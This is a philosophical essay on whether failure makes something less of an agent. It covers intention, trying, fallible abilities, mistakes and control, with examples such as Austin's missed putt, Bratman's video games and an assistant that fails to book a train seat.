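# Failure and Agency: Whether an Agent That Fails Is Less of an Agent, and How to Tell

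## What it means to act, to be able and to fail

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. People are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether animals, bacteria, robots and computer programs are also agents, and on what terms. The philosophy of action studies these questions, but Amaya complains in *Agency and Mistakes* that it mostly studies people who get things right. For example, someone wants a haircut, goes to the barber and gets one. But agents also miss, forget, give up, get the facts wrong, or do everything properly and find the shop shut. Does such a failure make something less of an agent, and how could an onlooker tell? This is an old question about people, and it has recently become a practical one about AI systems, because a researcher who sees a system fail at a task has to decide what the failure means.

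### Acting and intending

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines action as purposive behaviour that aims at some change in the world or in oneself. Its example is a person who raises her arm to reach a book on a high shelf. If her arm goes up because of a muscle spasm or because someone else lifts her wrist, the movement is something that happens to her. The word "act" also has looser uses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, fire acts on the log it burns, ants act in a stronger sense when they build a nest, and a person knitting a sweater acts in a stronger sense still. Much of the disagreement about agents is over which of these senses is enough to make something an agent.

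The standard view holds that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and that an intentional action is, roughly, something one does in carrying out an intention. Intending is more than wanting. A person may want clean teeth, believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still stay home because she doesn't intend to go. Most people who hold the standard view add that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way.

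Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe, the two philosophers most responsible for this view, also held that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Suppose you turn on a light and, without meaning to, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally. Likewise, a person who gets the wrong result has usually done something on purpose, and the wrong result can be her doing too.

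Acting does not require success. If a car hits a pedestrian the moment she steps off the kerb, it is still true that she was crossing the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) makes this point about most verbs of action. To try to do something is to act with the aim of doing it, whether or not one succeeds.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes, however, that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so only they can act for reasons. This implies that cats never act for reasons, a result few philosophers still accept. So strict a test also risks excluding much of what people do from habit, and it leaves unexplained how human agency could have developed, in infants or in evolution.

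The wider view counts simpler things as agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues for "minimal agency", which requires a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. The proposal also requires an agent to keep itself going by metabolism, so bacteria qualify but robots don't. But Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count both a sponge larva that swims toward light and settles on a reef and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room as agents of a modest kind. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if its path looks just like the larva's.

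### Having a goal and being able

The larva presumably differs from the sand in having a goal. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a minimal definition on which a system has a goal when it moves towards certain states in many different kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbance, so that attributing the goal helps an observer predict, understand or control its behaviour. A table has no goals, and neither does a pocket calculator, which does sums but has no state that it keeps seeking out. A chess program does have goals in this sense, since assuming that it wants to capture the queen is often the best available way to predict its next move. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour aims at a goal, and some researchers treat it as the whole of agency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, for instance, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, take agency to be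 acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

Dung's definition leans on what a system does across many situations, so a single miss is weak evidence that the goal was never there.

An ability, in the philosophers' sense, is a power that connects an agent with an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific ability with a tennis player. Miles from any court and without a racquet, a trained player has the general ability to serve. On the service line with racquet and ball she has the specific ability as well, meaning that nothing stands between her and a serve. (People who test AI systems speak of capability instead, and mean what a system can do when it makes full use of what it has.)

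The obvious definition of ability, that a person can do something exactly when she would do it if she tried, is wrong in two ways.

Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. By the definition, she lacked the ability to make it, which seems wrong. A defender can answer that she lacked only the specific ability, on that stroke, and kept the general one. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a case with the opposite problem. A person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one from the bowl if he chose to, but he is unable to choose it. By the definition, he is able to take one, yet he seems unable to. So neither a failed attempt nor the absence of an attempt establishes whether a person could have done something.

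A more recent proposal, by Jaster, replaces the single try with a proportion. On this view, the golfer is able to sink the putt if she sinks it in a high enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. One miss or one lucky hit then counts for little. One still has to settle how high the share must be and which situations are relevant.

### Three questions about "less agentic"

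People who ask whether a failure makes something "less agentic" could be asking any of three things:

- Is the thing an agent at all?
- Was this episode an exercise of its agency?
- How agentic is it, by degree?

Davidson's example of a climber shows that the answers can differ. The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go.

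The climber is plainly an agent, since he is an adult human being with the usual capacities. The usual verdict is that the loosening wasn't an exercise of his agency and happened to him much as a spasm would have. He is still about as agentic as anyone, and one attack of nerves doesn't change that. By contrast, a robotic vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg while it learns the room has very little agency. On Chai and Railton's view it is still an agent, and the bump is arguably part of its exercising the agency it has. Amaya makes a related point about excuses. Someone who says "it was an accident" denies that one piece of behaviour was within the reach of her agency, but she remains an agent in general.

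There is no agreed scale for degrees of agency. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each of which can be more or less developed: representing one's surroundings and options, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to the options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring the plan, learning when outcomes differ from what was expected, and doing all this without outside control. Dung lists five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. On both accounts, one agent can rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so the question of which is more agentic may have no overall answer.

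The two lists treat failure differently. For Chai and Railton, a system learns from mismatches between what it expected and what it got, so some failure is a normal part of being an agent. Dung rates a system high on efficacy only if it can act on the physical world successfully and without help. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move except to communicate with their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores high on everything else, and Dung still counts them as an agent.

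### Two standards for an action

Amaya distinguishes two kinds of standard that behaviour can fail to meet. Constitutive standards are those behaviour must meet to count as an exercise of agency at all. Success standards are those an exercise of agency must meet to count as successful. The least demanding success standard for an intentional action is that it does what the agent intended.

Theorists disagree about what the constitutive standards are. Most tie them to rationality in some way and agree that a human action must be a somewhat reasonable response to the circumstances, though not necessarily the best one. Some spell this out in terms of how mental states cause the behaviour, others in terms of the norms it responds to or the kind of explanation it has.

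The climber meets the success standard in a way, since he wanted the weight gone and it went, but his loosening grip doesn't meet the constitutive standard. Someone who boards the wrong plane by mistake meets the constitutive standard, because what she does is reasonable enough to be an action, but she doesn't meet the success standard, because it doesn't get her where she meant to go. A person whose arm jerks in a spasm and knocks over the glass she meant to lift meets neither. By definition, a failure doesn't meet a success standard, but that alone doesn't settle whether the behaviour met the constitutive one.

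Whether someone has succeeded depends partly on whose standard is used. Amaya's minimal standard is what the agent intended, whereas someone who sets a task judges by what she asked for. *Actions and ways of failing* (1960), an early attempt to classify these cases, distinguishes failing at something one tried to do, failing to try, and failing to do something without failing at anything one tried. A student who hands in no essay because he spent the evening successfully repairing a bicycle has failed by his teacher's standard, but not by any of his own that evening. The same paper contains the remark that one can decide to try but cannot decide to succeed, which is some reason to expect that success and agency will not correspond exactly.

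### The nine o'clock train

Someone asks an assistant to book a seat on Saturday's nine o'clock train. The assistant might be a person or a program. By evening there is no booking. Five stories would explain it:

1. It never aimed at booking. It replied "will do" and went on sorting the inbox.
2. It gave up early. The railway's website was slow, and it stopped at the first error message.
3. It misread the date. It looked up Sunday, when no train leaves at nine, and reported that there was no such train.
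4. It pressed the wrong button. It had the right day and the right train, and on the last page it hit "cancel" where it meant to hit "confirm".
5. The train was full. It did everything correctly, and every seat had gone.

The would-be traveller has no ticket in any of the five cases, but someone who offered them as excuses would be denying quite different things. Austin (1956) noticed this about excuses in general. One may deny that it is fair to say the person did it, deny that it is fair to say so without qualification (it was partly an accident, or a slip), or say that the person was really doing something else.

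If the assistant never aimed to book the ticket, it failed only by the traveller's standard. It could then be an automatic reply that answers every message with "will do", which on most views is not an agent at all. It could equally be a competent assistant with other things to do, or a clerk who leaves the ticket unbooked in protest at a pay cut. The clerk's protest looks like a perfectly good exercise of agency, even though it consists in not doing something. So the missing ticket seems to show that the assistant did not try to book it, but very little about what sort of thing the assistant is.

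Giving up early seems relevant to how much of an agent the assistant is. Dung defines a goal as something a system keeps pursuing despite disturbances, and an aim that one error message can end looks like a weak goal. But an assistant with forty other errands might be right to drop the booking. We also don't learn whether it could have made the booking, because it hardly tried.

An assistant that misreads the date resembles Davidson's traveller who boards a plane for London, Ontario, believing it is going to London, England. Each of the assistant's steps makes sense given what it believed. The fault appears to lie in the belief, and the assistant's agency looks intact, at least if reading dates doesn't count as part of being an agent.

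Pressing the wrong button is harder to classify. It is a slip, a mistake in carrying out an intention when the beliefs and aims behind it are in order. Amaya considers turning intentions into conduct a large part of what agents do, so the slip could be a poor exercise of agency, or pressing "cancel" might not have been an exercise of agency at all.

The full train seems to count least against the assistant. The assistant kept its general ability to book seats and lacked only the specific ability to book that one, as the tennis player without a racquet lacks the specific ability to serve. Yet Amaya lists "bad luck" among the phrases people use to deny that something was an exercise of their agency at all. The phrase fits the missing ticket, which the assistant did not cause, but not the search and the attempt to get a seat, which it carried out on purpose and without a mistake.

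## Trying and failing: what is still done when the aim is missed

Telling the assistant's search for a seat apart from the missing ticket requires a way to distinguish what a person did from what merely happened. The best-known proposal comes from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which includes his 1971 paper "Agency".

### One event under several descriptions

Davidson describes three ways a man may spill his coffee. He may spill it on purpose, he may empty his cup on purpose thinking that it holds tea, or someone may jog his arm. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but the spilling is his action only in the first two. In the second case he didn't mean to spill coffee, but he meant to empty the cup, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee were the same event. Davidson's general test is that an event is a person's action if there is at least one description under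 which he did it intentionally.

Hamlet intentionally kills a man behind a wall hanging, not knowing that the man is Polonius. He doesn't kill Polonius intentionally, but he still kills him, because there is only one killing and it is his. Likewise, a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea, but instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the sinking would not have been his act.

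The traveller who boards the wrong plane fits the same pattern. His wish to get to England and his belief about the plane explain why he boarded a plane marked "London". Boarding a plane to Ontario was still his action, but to explain why he did that, we also have to say where the plane was going, which he didn't know.

On Davidson's account, most mistakes are actions. A person has to be reading a sign to misread it, and calculating to get a sum wrong. Cancelling the booking was the assistant's own action, provided it pressed "cancel" on purpose. But not everything that goes wrong while someone acts is an action. When Davidson trips over the edge of a rug on his way to breakfast, his walking is an action and causes the trip, but the trip is a separate event that happens to him.

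Davidson also holds that an action ends with the agent's bodily movement. When a queen pours poison into the king's ear and he dies some time later, Davidson denies that killing him is a second thing she does after moving her hand. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he writes, though he later added that the sentence misleads out of context. If he is right, a queen whose poison turns out to be stale may have done just what the successful queen did, although only the successful queen's movement also fits the description "killing the king".

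In *Agents and their actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) deny that when someone does one thing by doing another, the two are typically the same action. They also hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description. Fidgeting is a plausible example, since people often fidget without noticing and for no purpose. If fidgeting is an action, Davidson's test is too narrow. This matters less for failed attempts, because a person who attempts something has a purpose.

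### Must one expect to succeed?

Doing something intentionally requires success in the trivial sense that it requires doing it, but a person can intend to do something without doing it. Davidson points out that a man can intend to build a squirrel house and never start work on it.

Whether intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed is more contested. Paul Grice thought that intending, in the strict sense, does require it. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then mentions that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice thought the man should have added "if I am not in prison". Davidson replied that the man's first remark was misleading but true. The man could never finish listing everything that might stop him. Reasons for intending to do something also differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor who sees a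 squall coming intends to shorten sail because the boat might otherwise capsize, but that danger is not in itself evidence that he will shorten sail.

Davidson's best-known example here is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) adds that he might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home even though he knows that, once on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He plans to stop without believing that he will.

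### The two video games

The natural view, which Bratman calls the simple view, is that anyone who does a thing intentionally must have intended to do it. If intending required belief in success, the carbon copy example would refute this view, because the man would make ten copies intentionally without intending to. But a defender of the view can drop the belief requirement, and the bookshop example is a reason to drop it. Bratman therefore argues from the weaker premise that a rational person won't have intentions she believes she can't carry out together, since people use intentions to plan. Desires don't have to meet this condition. Someone can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but she can't sensibly plan to do both.

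Suppose a player is steering a missile towards a target in a hard video game. She doubts that she will hit the target, but she does, through skill, and so she hits it intentionally. Now suppose she plays a second game at the same time with her other hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally. Since she is trying just as hard to hit target 2, a defender of the simple view has to say that she intends to hit each target, which is not yet a problem for the view.

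But suppose the two machines are linked so that they shut down if both targets are about to be hit, which makes it impossible to hit both. There is a reward for hitting either one. The player knows all this and still tries for both, because she will probably miss any given target and two attempts give her a better chance than one. She hits target 1 by skill, as before.

On the simple view, she intended to hit target 1. By symmetry, she also intended to hit target 2. That would give her two intentions she knew she couldn't both carry out, which would be irrational. But the way she plays isn't irrational. Bratman concludes that she didn't intend to hit either target, although she hit one of them intentionally.

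One reply is that Bratman's player intended only to hit "one of the two targets", and that this is all she did intentionally. Bratman accepts this about someone who fires a single shot at two targets standing close together. But his player steers each missile separately, corrects its course by watching its target, and stops trying for target 1 when she sees that she has hit it.

Another reply is that the reward gives her a good reason to have both intentions, even though they clash. Bratman answers that it gives her a reason to *try* for both, and that she can try for a target without flatly intending to hit it. Levy, in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, disagrees and thinks that intending both hits looks perfectly rational. In later work Bratman says that a "guiding desire" steers the player's attempts, and Levy cites Hugh McCann's complaint that Bratman posits more intention-like states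 than he needs. The complaint has some force, since a guiding desire does most of what we would expect an intention to do.

Both sides agree, though, that the player's strategy is rational. She knew before she started that at least one of her two attempts would fail.

### Can trying itself fail?

In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue that even if people can fail at anything else they aim at, they cannot fail at trying. They call a doing "agentially perfect" if, necessarily, a person does it if and only if she tries to do it. Staying calm is not agentially perfect, since a tired parent can try to stay calm and fly into a rage. They argue that trying is agentially perfect, so that for any X, a person tries to do X if and only if she tries to try to do X.

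The argument that trying to try guarantees trying goes roughly as follows. Suppose you ask a friend whether she tried to lift a rock with her mind. It would be odd for her to answer, "No, but I tried to try." If she held back on purpose, it is hard to see what she did that counts as trying to try. If she bungled it, it is hard to see what she did wrong, since scrunching up her face differently presumably would not have made it a real attempt. The argument for the converse, that trying guarantees trying to try, is that if someone advises you to try to try something impossible, you can follow the advice simply by trying it.

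All this depends on a very permissive sense of "try", in which buying a plane ticket to Nepal can count as trying to climb Everest. In everyday speech, "trying to try" can mean something half-hearted. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trying to Try*, writes that a person who aims only to have done her best with the money in her pocket has a much easier goal than someone who aims to succeed. In the permissive sense, the half-hearted person is trying too. But someone can surely try to try *hard* and find that she is slacking, so she can fail to make the effort she intended even if she cannot fail to try.

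The argument also requires that people can try to do what they believe to be impossible. Suppose they can't, and consider someone who is certain that squaring the circle is impossible but wrongly believes that people can try to do what they think is impossible. She couldn't try to square the circle, but it seems that she could try to try, in which case it would be possible to fail at trying.

McGinn holds in *Trying* that nobody can try to do something they believe is impossible. Holguín and Lederman reply with the example of someone who wants to show a wall company's shareholders that a brick wall will stand. She has to try to push it over, because the demonstration would be a fraud if she only pretended to try. She may not even want the wall to fall, so if trying is acting with an aim, she can take on an aim without wanting to reach it.

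Fred Adams has objected that, if people can try to do what they think is impossible, nothing determines which impossible thing they are trying to do. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, illustrates the objection by saying that it seems he could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing his abstract. The objection does not seem to apply to the wall example, because pushing is how anyone would try to topple a wall. It is harder to avoid in the example of frowning at a rock in order to lift it.

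### What trying leaves out

Holguín and Lederman come close to saying that trying is the part of agency that failure leaves untouched. They call the barest form of trying "a place where agency gets its start", and they argue that people do everything they do intentionally by trying, except for side effects. (Someone who runs a marathon knowing that it will ruin her heirloom shoes arguably ruins them intentionally without trying to.) If Holguín and Lederman are right, a golfer who misses a putt and a golfer who sinks it have both tried, and neither could have failed at that part.

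But a person can be unable to try at all. Holguín and Lederman imagine a chip in someone's brain that kills her as soon as it detects the activity that would normally come before a certain attempt. They also mention a prime number with more digits than there are atoms in the universe. If nobody can get the number in mind, nobody can try to prove that it is prime. In both cases the person doesn't try to try either, so these aren't cases of trying to try and failing. The claim is only that *if* she tries to try, she tries. Confusion or a faulty brain can still prevent an attempt from beginning. An onlooker would then see a person doing nothing, rather than a failed attempt.

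Trying also doesn't show that the rest of someone's agency is intact. A brainwashed person tries to do many things, and Holguín and Lederman accept that what she tries to do may not be under her control.

A person who is paralysed can still try to move. William James described a blindfolded patient who is told to raise a numbed arm and is surprised, when the blindfold comes off, that it hasn't moved. Many philosophers conclude that he tried, and that people also perform a mental act of trying every time they raise an arm in the ordinary way. Others doubt that there can be "naked" trying, with no movement at all. According to *Actions and ways of failing*, a person who tries must have done the things that constitute trying, and believing that one is trying is not the same as trying. By that standard, perhaps the patient only believes that he tried.

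Ludwig (2021), in *Let me go and try*, denies that trying is a distinct kind of episode. On his account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". He accounts for the patient by letting "did something" cover more than ordinary actions. A failed attempt then consists of whatever the person did and her aim in doing it, with no separate act of trying that survives the failure.

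Levy argues, more radically, that successfully acting on an intention and failing to carry it out share no state of intending. On his view, the failure is a botched intentional action, which we understand by reference to the successful kind, as we understand a broken clock by reference to a working one. Part of his evidence is that people whose attempts go wrong behave differently, by trying again, switching to other means or giving up. He also argues that "she is expanding the business" can be a better explanation than "she intends to expand it" for why a chief executive is interviewing candidates, because an executive whose expansion had stalled might hesitate to hire.

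This may show that success is worth mentioning when we explain what people do, but it is weaker evidence that the two executives have no intention in common. People usually change course only after they notice that an attempt is going wrong, and an unchanged intention combined with that discovery would explain the change quite well.

### Getting what one wanted without acting

Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens from nerves, has the opposite problem: he gets what he wanted without trying for it.

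The case is awkward for Davidson's own theory. The climber's belief and desire cause his grip to loosen, and they would also give him a reason to loosen it. The standard view therefore needs the proviso that mental states cause an action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

Things can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man performs an action, firing the gun, and he really tries to kill his enemy. He even gets the result he wanted, but he doesn't kill his enemy intentionally.

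The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle these cases. Some philosophers require the result to follow the agent's plan, at least roughly, which rules out the pigs case because the plan included no stampede. To handle the climber, others require the agent's movements to respond to circumstances. A man letting go on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, but the nervous climber wouldn't. Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during the movement rather than before it. On his view, a person who is acting guides her body's movements, and the climber isn't guiding his.

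Bratman gave much the same reason for saying that the player hit target 1 intentionally. She watched that target and corrected the missile's course as it flew. But she may have steered the missile that missed just as carefully. So guidance looks like a better sign that someone is acting than success does, because the climber succeeds without guidance and the player can fail despite it.

### Losing on purpose

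A tennis player who has taken money to lose hits the ball into the net on match point. Her performance is a failure if described as playing to win, but a success if described as losing as agreed. Losing without anyone noticing may take a good deal of skill.

Davidson remarks that, "Freudian paradox aside", one cannot intend to fail. He has in mind mistakes such as misreading and miscalculating. A pupil who deliberately writes down the wrong answer to a sum hasn't miscalculated. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to lose a match hasn't misjudged the shot that loses it, and in losing she does what she intended. Only the spectators, who expect her to play to win, can say that she has failed.

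Holguín and Lederman describe a chess player who, like the tennis player, doesn't want to win. His opponent is a much stronger friend, who has a 99% chance of winning and would be devastated to lose. The friend would be equally devastated to detect a sham attempt, so the chess player tries as hard as he can to win. If he loses, as he probably will, he has failed at something he tried to do, whereas the tennis player has not.

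The tennis player could also throw a point by standing still while the ball goes past her. Alvarez and Hyman hold that failing to do something can be intentional without being an action. Davidson uses "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing fast, so he could count her standing still as an action. On either view, she intentionally lets the ball go by.

A tennis player who is trying to lose a match can fail. If she aims a ball well beyond the baseline but it drops on the line and wins her the point, then by Davidson's test winning the point is something she did, and it is also the only thing she got wrong in the match.

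## Mistakes as poor exercises of an ability

A man means to pour coffee into a cup but pours it onto the table. By Davidson's test, the spilling is something he did, because he tilted the pot on purpose. But did he use his ability to pour coffee badly, or did he do something else without using that ability? People are agents largely because they have abilities and use them, so the answer affects how mistakes bear on agency. If he used the ability badly, he was exercising his agency throughout, but if he didn't use it, his agency seems to have stopped when the coffee missed the cup.

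### Is there exercise without success?

Alan Millar thinks that nobody exercises an ability to do something without doing it. "There is no gap between manifestation and success," he wrote in 2009, and by manifesting an ability he means exercising it. Carter's *Exercising Abilities* illustrates the view with someone who is able to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If Millar is right, she exercises that ability only when she beats Kasparov, and not when she draws with him, even if she does so a million times in a row.

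Carter thinks this is false, and begins with people who seem to exercise one ability by doing something else. Paul has to clear a bar at 10 feet to make his school's pole-vaulting team. A rival tells him the bar will be at 13 feet, so Paul sets it there and clears it. It would be silly for the coach to ask him to clear 10 feet as well. Carter concludes that Paul has already exercised his ability to clear a 10-foot bar, even though he hasn't cleared a bar at that height. Similarly, the hero of the novel *Ender's Game* uses his ability to win simulated battles to win what turns out to be a real one.

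Millar had already answered the pole-vault case. He says the higher jump may only *indicate* that Paul can clear the lower bar, since some odd circumstance could always prevent someone who can clear the higher bar from clearing the lower one. Carter replies that an odd circumstance could separate any two distinct abilities, so by that test having one ability would never mean having another. This seems right, but it doesn't make the example work. The coach wanted evidence that Paul could clear 10 feet, and a jump can be excellent evidence of an ability without being an exercise of it.

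Carter's argument from timing is better. Someone who has run for half an hour was running during every part of that half hour, but someone who has run a mile in four minutes didn't run a mile during any shorter part of the four minutes. If exercising the ability to run a mile just is running a mile, then the runner isn't exercising it at any point along the way. It is more natural to think she starts exercising it when she sets off. A defender of Millar could say that she is exercising it at the half-mile mark because she is running a mile at that moment. But a runner who collapses a few yards later was also running a mile at that mark, just as the pedestrian hit by a car at the kerb was crossing the road. So the defender would have to admit that this runner exercised the ability too.

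Millar has an unusual way of dealing with abilities that mostly fail. Suppose he can sink a basketball from 10 metres about 10% of the time. He says that he exercises this ability only over a series of throws with a success rate of roughly 10%, and that neither a single hit nor a near miss exercises it. Carter applies this to the baseball player Ted Williams, whose batting average was .344, or 344 hits in every 1,000 turns at bat. Williams batted 7,706 times, so he would have exercised his famous ability only seven times in his career. (Carter's count is a little unfair, because 43 hits in 125 also make .344. But 61 times in more than twenty years is hardly better.)

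Practice is another difficulty for Millar. People improve a skill by working at the limit of what they can do, where they fail a lot, and some coaches make training harder than competition. If failed attempts didn't exercise an ability, much of the practice that improves it wouldn't involve using it.

### Spilling, dropping and misremembering

Heering (2024), in *Failure and Success in Agency*, argues from more ordinary failures. People spill water, drop things, miss objects that others throw to them, misremember lines and mess up songs. His argument runs as follows:

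1. Agency consists partly in making mistakes like these, and not only in doing things successfully.
2. A person who makes such a mistake does something, but what she does falls short of the thing she has the ability to do. Spilling the water isn't pouring it into the glass.
3. We can understand what she does only as a subpar exercise of that very ability.
4. If exercising an ability required success, there could be no such subpar exercises.
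5. So exercising an ability doesn't require success.

The argument depends on the claim that only a subpar exercise of the missed ability can explain the mistake. For spilling, this is plausible but not obvious. A cat that knocks over a jug also spills water, but we call a waiter's spill a bungled pouring because he was tipping the jug towards a glass, and perhaps his aim is enough to explain that. Similarly, a person who drops a plate she was carrying has failed at carrying it, unlike someone who lets go of it on purpose, but the difference could again lie in her aim.

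Misremembering supports Heering better. An actor can misremember a line only if he has learned it. Otherwise he can only guess at it or make it up. This mistake seems to require the ability that the actor used poorly, much as Davidson said that a person has to be reading a sign to misread it.

Not every failure is a poor exercise of an ability, though. Someone who has never learned to catch will miss a ball, just as a good fielder will on a bad day, but she has no ability to catch that she could exercise badly. Heering's conclusion is plausible only for people who have the ability.

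If he is right about them, that helps explain why failing isn't in itself irrational. *The irrational failure to act* argues that rationality requires people to act, not just to form intentions. An obvious objection is that anyone who tried and failed would then be irrational. The paper replies that rationality requires people only to exercise the fallible abilities they have. That reply works only if a person can exercise an ability and still fail.

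### Was it a lesser ability?

A defender of Millar can agree that someone who bungles a task exercises an ability, but deny that it is the ability to do that task. Jaster gives this answer to an earlier version of Heering's objection in *Nicht (ganz) agentive Fähigkeiten, unterlassene Handlungen und misslungene Versuche*. She says that someone who pours all the coffee beside the cup has exercised the ability to grasp the pot and move it towards the cup, but not the ability to pour coffee. Someone who gets half of it into the cup has poured coffee, though not very well. Someone who makes the wrong decision has exercised the ability to make a decision at all, and deciding at all can be a success if time is short or if dithering would be worse than choosing wrongly.

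This handles two of the three cases well. Jaster points out that "success" here means only that the person does the thing, not that she does it especially well. A messy pouring is therefore not a counterexample, and neither is a wrong decision, since it is still a decision.

It is harder to see a failure as a poor exercise of the ability to pour when the cup stays empty. Suppose an experienced waiter and a small child who has never poured anything each try to fill a cup, and each misses completely because someone moves the cup at the last moment. Both grasp a pot and move it towards the cup. But the waiter tips the pot to the right angle and starts to level it when the cup would have been nearly full, while the child just tips it. The waiter's ability to pour seems to explain this difference, and it could hardly do so if he wasn't using it.

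Jaster could add more lesser abilities to the list, such as tilting the pot to the right angle, judging how much has come out, and stopping in time. But once the listed abilities explain everything the waiter did, it is hard to see how together they differ from the ability to pour coffee.

Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, make a similar point about archery. Anna, an accomplished archer, does everything right, but a gust of wind blows her arrow off course. Bela, a complete novice, hits the target by coincidence. Mayr and Vetter say that Anna exercised her ability to hit the target and that Bela, who has no such ability, exercised none. They grant that there may be a sense of "exercise" in which Anna didn't exercise hers, so the dispute is partly verbal. But it is also about what explains Anna's behaviour, and on that question they seem to have the better case.

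### Austin's missed putt

The example of the golfer who misses an easy putt comes from J. L. Austin, who told the story about himself. He anticipated the reply that he kept the general ability and lacked only the specific one. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox, 2023) quotes a footnote in which he says that he is "talking about conditions as they precisely were". He means that he could have holed the putt then and there, even though he missed, not that he would have holed it in better light or on a flatter green. Unlike the tennis player without a racquet, he had everything he needed for the shot.

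Philosophers disagree about Austin's verdict. Some hold that he had only the general ability. They would perhaps add that someone who is able to do something on a particular occasion can't fail if they try. But then every failed attempt would show that the person was unable to succeed at the time. We could no longer say that Austin could have holed his putt and that a golfer with a broken wrist could not, and we would need another way to mark a difference that we already mark well with "could" and "couldn't".

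If Austin is right, an ability to do something on a single occasion can be fallible, and some such abilities are more fallible than others. Storrs-Fox imagines Austin playing golf with a professional, Bennett. Both are able to hole the putt, but she is better able to, because her ability is less liable to fail.

### Seven in ten, and one in fifty

How fallible can an ability be before it is no ability at all? Jaster, in *Agents’ Abilities*, calls her proportional account of ability the "success view". The proportion is a simple fraction:

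share of successes = (relevant situations in which the person intends to do X and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do X)

Suppose one basketball player sinks 7 free throws in 10 and another sinks 1 in 50, and that these rates hold across all the situations that matter. Their shares are 0.7 and 0.02. If having the ability requires a share of at least one half, only the first player is able to sink a free throw.

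But a bar of one half can't be right for everything. Ted Williams was one of the best hitters in baseball with a share of 0.344, which would be very poor for free throws. The right bar also depends on the purpose of the question. Someone who wins a prize if any of fifty throws goes in might sensibly say that the second player can do it, since her chance of at least one hit is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if the throws are independent). Jaster accepts that statements about ability depend on context in this way.

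The two players also show how much an onlooker can learn from one throw. Suppose he knows he is watching one of them and thinks either is equally likely. If she misses, the chance that she is the better player falls from 50% to about 23%, because the better player misses 30% of the time and the other 98%. If she scores, it rises to about 97%. One success is much better evidence of ability here than one failure is of inability, because the weaker player so rarely succeeds by luck. If the task were to call a coin toss, a success would be very little evidence of ability.

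Storrs-Fox objects to judging an ability only by the situations in which a person intends or tries to do something. Suppose that on 100 occasions Emma would be glad to take a sweet from a bowl. On 97 of them she tries, and she takes one every time. On the other three she gets distracted before she tries. Counting only the 97 would make her ability infallible, but it isn't, because there is a small risk that she won't get as far as trying.

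Jaster has since accepted a change, suggested by David Löwenstein, that might help. It counts the situations in which doing X *would be a success*, whether or not the person intends to do it. The supporting example was a pianist who can play the middle of "Für Elise" when he gets to it, but can't start there. He has some ability to play the middle, although forming the intention to play it doesn't lead him to succeed. Emma's three distracted moments could presumably also be counted, since taking a sweet would have been a success then too.

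The better player still misses three throws in ten. If exercising an ability requires success, she exercises hers on seven throws and does something else on the other three, even though there may be no noticeable difference in how she throws. Carter instead proposes that a performance exercises an ability if the person, with the same skill and in the same condition, would succeed in enough similar situations in which she tried. By that standard, all ten throws exercise the same ability.

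### Control

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) starts from control instead of ability. His example of someone who lacks control is Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has just seen a film about believing in oneself. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one.

Shepherd measures Frankie's control by holding Frankie's intention fixed and varying the circumstances. The ball might come in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. Frankie's degree of control is the share of these circumstances in which he would hit a home run, and that share is presumably close to zero. The set of circumstances has to be large enough that adding more wouldn't change the result much, and whoever chooses it has to specify what stays fixed and what varies.

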